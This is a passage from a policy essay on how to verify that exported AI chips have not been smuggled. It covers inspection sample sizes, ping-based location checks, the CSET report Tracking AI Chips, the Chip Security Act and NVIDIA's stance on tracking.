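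These figures assume that the test always detects a replica. If it detects only half of them, the sample must be about twice as large, or roughly 119 servers in the 5 per cent case. If the replicas carry copied labels and the inspector only reads labels, the test detects none of them. The inspector could then scan all 2,107 servers and find a different valid number on each, even if every one were a replica.

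The inspectors also have to choose the servers themselves, after arriving and after all movement on the site has stopped. If the operator learns the list a day earlier, it can borrow 58 real servers.

Inspectors should sample from both the register and the data center floor. They can pick identifiers from the register and ask the operator to produce those servers, which exposes missing ones. They can also pick servers from the floor and look them up in the register, which exposes replicas with invented numbers and real servers that nobody declared. Accountants check warehouse stock in a similar way.

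### Scanning, opening and switching on

Inspectors can scan a mark, open the case or switch the server on. The times below are assumptions for one inspector with the server already within reach, and they exclude travel.

| Check | Time per server | 58 servers | 279 servers | All 2,107 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the code on the case | 15 seconds | 15 minutes | 1.2 hours | 9 hours |
| Open the case and scan eight modules | 10 minutes | 10 hours | 47 hours | 351 hours |
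| Switch on and request signed replies | 30 minutes | 29 hours | 140 hours | 1,054 hours |

Scanning all the cases takes about a working day, so there is little reason to scan only a sample. Scanning catches invented numbers, duplicates and servers that belong somewhere else. Opening the cases also exposes empty shells and crude replicas, but a patient forger could put imitation modules inside, and only the signed replies would expose a copy that good. Inspectors can shorten the total wait by starting several servers together, but a server with eight data-centre GPUs can draw around 10 kilowatts under load, and a warehouse may not have the wiring or cooling to run many at once.

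Some real servers will also fail to start. If 2 per cent of an honest operator's servers are broken, a sample of 58 will contain about one. Inspectors can't treat every failure as fraud, so they would open the failed server, scan its modules, and send a module to the maker if they still had doubts.

A reasonable inspection might scan every case, open and switch on 58 servers, and test more if anything looks wrong. Two inspectors could probably do that in three days.

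BIS can't inspect every site. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, calls on-site inspections effective but labour-intensive and recommends them for high-risk exports. The administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, which Avellar says wouldn't fully close the agency's resource gap. Exporters could inspect their own customers, or BIS could accredit independent auditors, though no accreditation system exists yet. Auditors should preferably not depend on the seller for their fees, given what prosecutors allege about Super Micro's "friendly" auditor. Avellar also considers video walkthroughs, which are cheaper but easier to stage, including with AI-generated video.

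### Measuring distance with a ping

Inspectors don't have to travel if a GPU can show roughly where it is. In ping-based location verification, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the GPU a random challenge. The GPU signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures the round-trip time *t*. No signal travels faster than light, so the GPU must be within a distance of *ct*/2 of the landmark, where *c* is the speed of light.

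If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a GPU in 10 milliseconds, the GPU is within 1,500 km, which rules out Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. A dishonest owner can add delay to make the GPU seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald describes the result as a way to "rule out that the chip is further away". It doesn't give an exact address. Signals in real networks travel more slowly and less directly than light in a vacuum, so the landmark has to be fairly near the data centre, especially if the data centre is close to the Chinese border.

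In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough public assessment of these checks. *Tracking AI Chips* compares physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation, and judges whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Co-author Jacob Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

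CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. But every scenario comes from the same model, so running more of them can't correct a mistake in the model. CSET recommends pings as the main system, with inspectors following up leads. It also recommends that one central body know where each chip is meant to be, even after several sales, and that a certified third party run the servers. The central body's records would amount to a register, though CSET presents the arrangement as a way to assign responsibility for reporting.

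CSET concludes that location verification would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but that its "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. It calls the cost feasible but non-trivial. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* had earlier estimated that a software-only scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET's assessment is safer to plan with, since somebody also has to investigate the leads.

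A GPU in a crate can't answer a ping, and Avellar notes that the method reveals little during shipping and warehousing. A smuggled GPU that never connects to a landmark won't answer either. Tee and Happel raise the risk that someone could extract a GPU's key. That person could then answer from a computer in Singapore while the GPU runs in China.

A permanent mark would help an inspector find GPUs that have stopped replying to pings, though it wouldn't make the pings more secure. Suppose 300 of a site's 10,000 GPUs stop replying. Some are broken, some are on a shelf and some may be in another country. The inspector has their identifiers but can't contact them electronically. If the modules have codes on their board edges, the inspector can scan the shelves and cross off the ones that are there. Those modules can then go through the usual tests for substitution.

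In physical inspections, the mark lets inspectors draw a sample from the register and stops an operator from presenting the same server twice. The mark probably wouldn't overturn CSET's cost comparison, because travel and labour would still cost far more than reading the labels.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make some kind of check compulsory. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) offered a further revision for the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

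Huizenga's text would give the Commerce Department 210 days to report on possible methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to put them into effect. After that, any covered AI chip sent to a foreign country, or transferred within one, would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted it. The definition includes pings, periodic on-site audits or inventories, and periodic attestations by a trustworthy company that controls the chips and their repair and disposal. Here an attestation is a company's statement that all its chips are accounted for, rather than a chip's signed reply. The department could accept another mechanism that demonstrates "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

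A permanent mark couldn't satisfy this requirement by itself, because it reads the same in Singapore and Shenzhen and so doesn't show where the chip is. But an on-site inventory that used the marks to establish which chips are present would satisfy it.

It is less clear whether the department could require the marks. The text says that nothing in it directs the department to mandate a location mechanism that needs "physical changes to hardware". A supporter of marks could argue that this clause doesn't apply because an engraving identifies a chip and doesn't locate it. A chip maker could reply that the engraving's only purpose is to make location checks work. The text also doesn't direct the department to impose requirements on companies that only fabricate chips, such as TSMC, so any duty to mark would probably fall on designers such as NVIDIA.

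Under the amendment, the department "may" also keep a register of each covered chip's location and current user, and may require anyone involved in the chip's design, sale or distribution to supply the information. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that the register should be compulsory. Rehman admits to having no legal background, but the point is good because inspectors need a list to compare with what they find. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. An operator with a month's warning could prepare for an audit of any sample size in the table.

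Parts of the text have become weaker. The 2025 version set a 180-day deadline for the first mechanisms, Rehman notes, while the March 2026 version allowed a year. The March version said the final rule "includes" a duty to report chips whose location nobody can confirm, but Huizenga's version says it "may include" one.

In its cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the March version of the bill to require the equivalent of ten more BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million by 2031. They would write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people could perhaps supervise auditors, but they couldn't inspect the world's data centres.

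The Act wasn't law as of 5 December 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes it as one of three chip bills senators were considering for the defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for such measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Two days later, McGuire thought Congress would probably pass three export-control measures by the end of the year. Negotiators could still change the wording.

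### What NVIDIA reportedly told Foster

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who co-sponsors the bill, gives a different account of NVIDIA's view. According to Newsroom America's summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review, Foster said NVIDIA's representatives privately responded to the measures with "yeah, of course we can do this", but never put it in writing. NVIDIA didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm his account.

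Foster has a bill to promote, and the account is secondhand, but it fits with a service NVIDIA already offers that can indicate which country a customer's GPUs are in. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, independent experts agreed with Foster that much of the necessary technology was already in NVIDIA's chips. The association's statement could also be partly accurate. NVIDIA may be able to send a ping while other members can't, and a system that works for willing customers is still untested against smugglers.

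NVIDIA's stated objection is about security. In August 2025 it urged policymakers to drop proposals for hardware-level tracking or disabling features, which it called "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*). Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over suspected tracking functions in its H20 chips, so it also had a commercial reason to reject such features publicly.

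CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. This overstates the clause, which says only that the bill doesn't direct the department to require them. The company may also worry about Foster's other plans. He told MIT Technology Review that he intends to propose a law requiring advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate.

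An engraved code avoids most of this argument because it transmits nothing, can't switch anything off and gives a hacker no way into the chip. Chip makers might accept marks more readily than pings, though they could still object to the cost, the risk of cracked dies and the reporting duties.

### Privacy, old chips and other makers

A register creates privacy problems even if the marks don't. It would show how much computing power each company has and where, which would interest competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services. Making it public, as the non-profit proposal suggests, would let outsiders find errors, but the risk seems too high for hardware worth millions of dollars a rack. A better compromise would be a public page where anyone could enter a chip's identifier and learn only whether the owner had reported the chip missing. Officials could see more, but the system would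 record every search. Random serial numbers would keep outsiders from finding valid identifiers by trying every number in turn.

The register could also leave out small buyers. Huizenga's text covers only products designed or marketed for data centres, so it wouldn't apply to a student's gaming card. It also wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, but a smuggler can buy GPUs in Virginia and hide them in an export shipment. The register would contain those GPUs' identifiers only if the maker had entered every chip at the factory, wherever the first buyer was.

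Chips already sold are a larger gap. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips to China in 2024 and 2025, and the owners of those chips won't volunteer them for engraving. Even honest owners may be slow, as the Defense Department was with its old equipment. But NVIDIA presumably still knows which serial numbers it made and who first bought them. It could load those records into the register and list each module as unconfirmed until somebody presented it. When modules came in for repair or resale, technicians could check the silicon and then add permanent marks. The unconfirmed entries would include many forgotten and broken modules along with the smuggled ones, so investigators would do best to start with buyers who couldn't account for hundreds of modules at once.

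Some makers would remain outside an American scheme. Companies that design accelerators for their own data centres and sell only cloud access would have few transfers to report, so a register could cover them mainly through factory records and inspections. Chinese makers such as Huawei would have no reason to join. Huizenga's text lets the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and enough foreign chips are available outside the rules.

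Huawei's absence from the register matters little for export control, which aims to find American chips that have gone where they shouldn't. It would matter for a treaty to limit AI development, because a country could declare every NVIDIA GPU it owned, pass every inspection, and still train a forbidden model on unregistered domestic accelerators. The treaty would have to require Huawei to mark its chips too, and China to let foreign inspectors count them.
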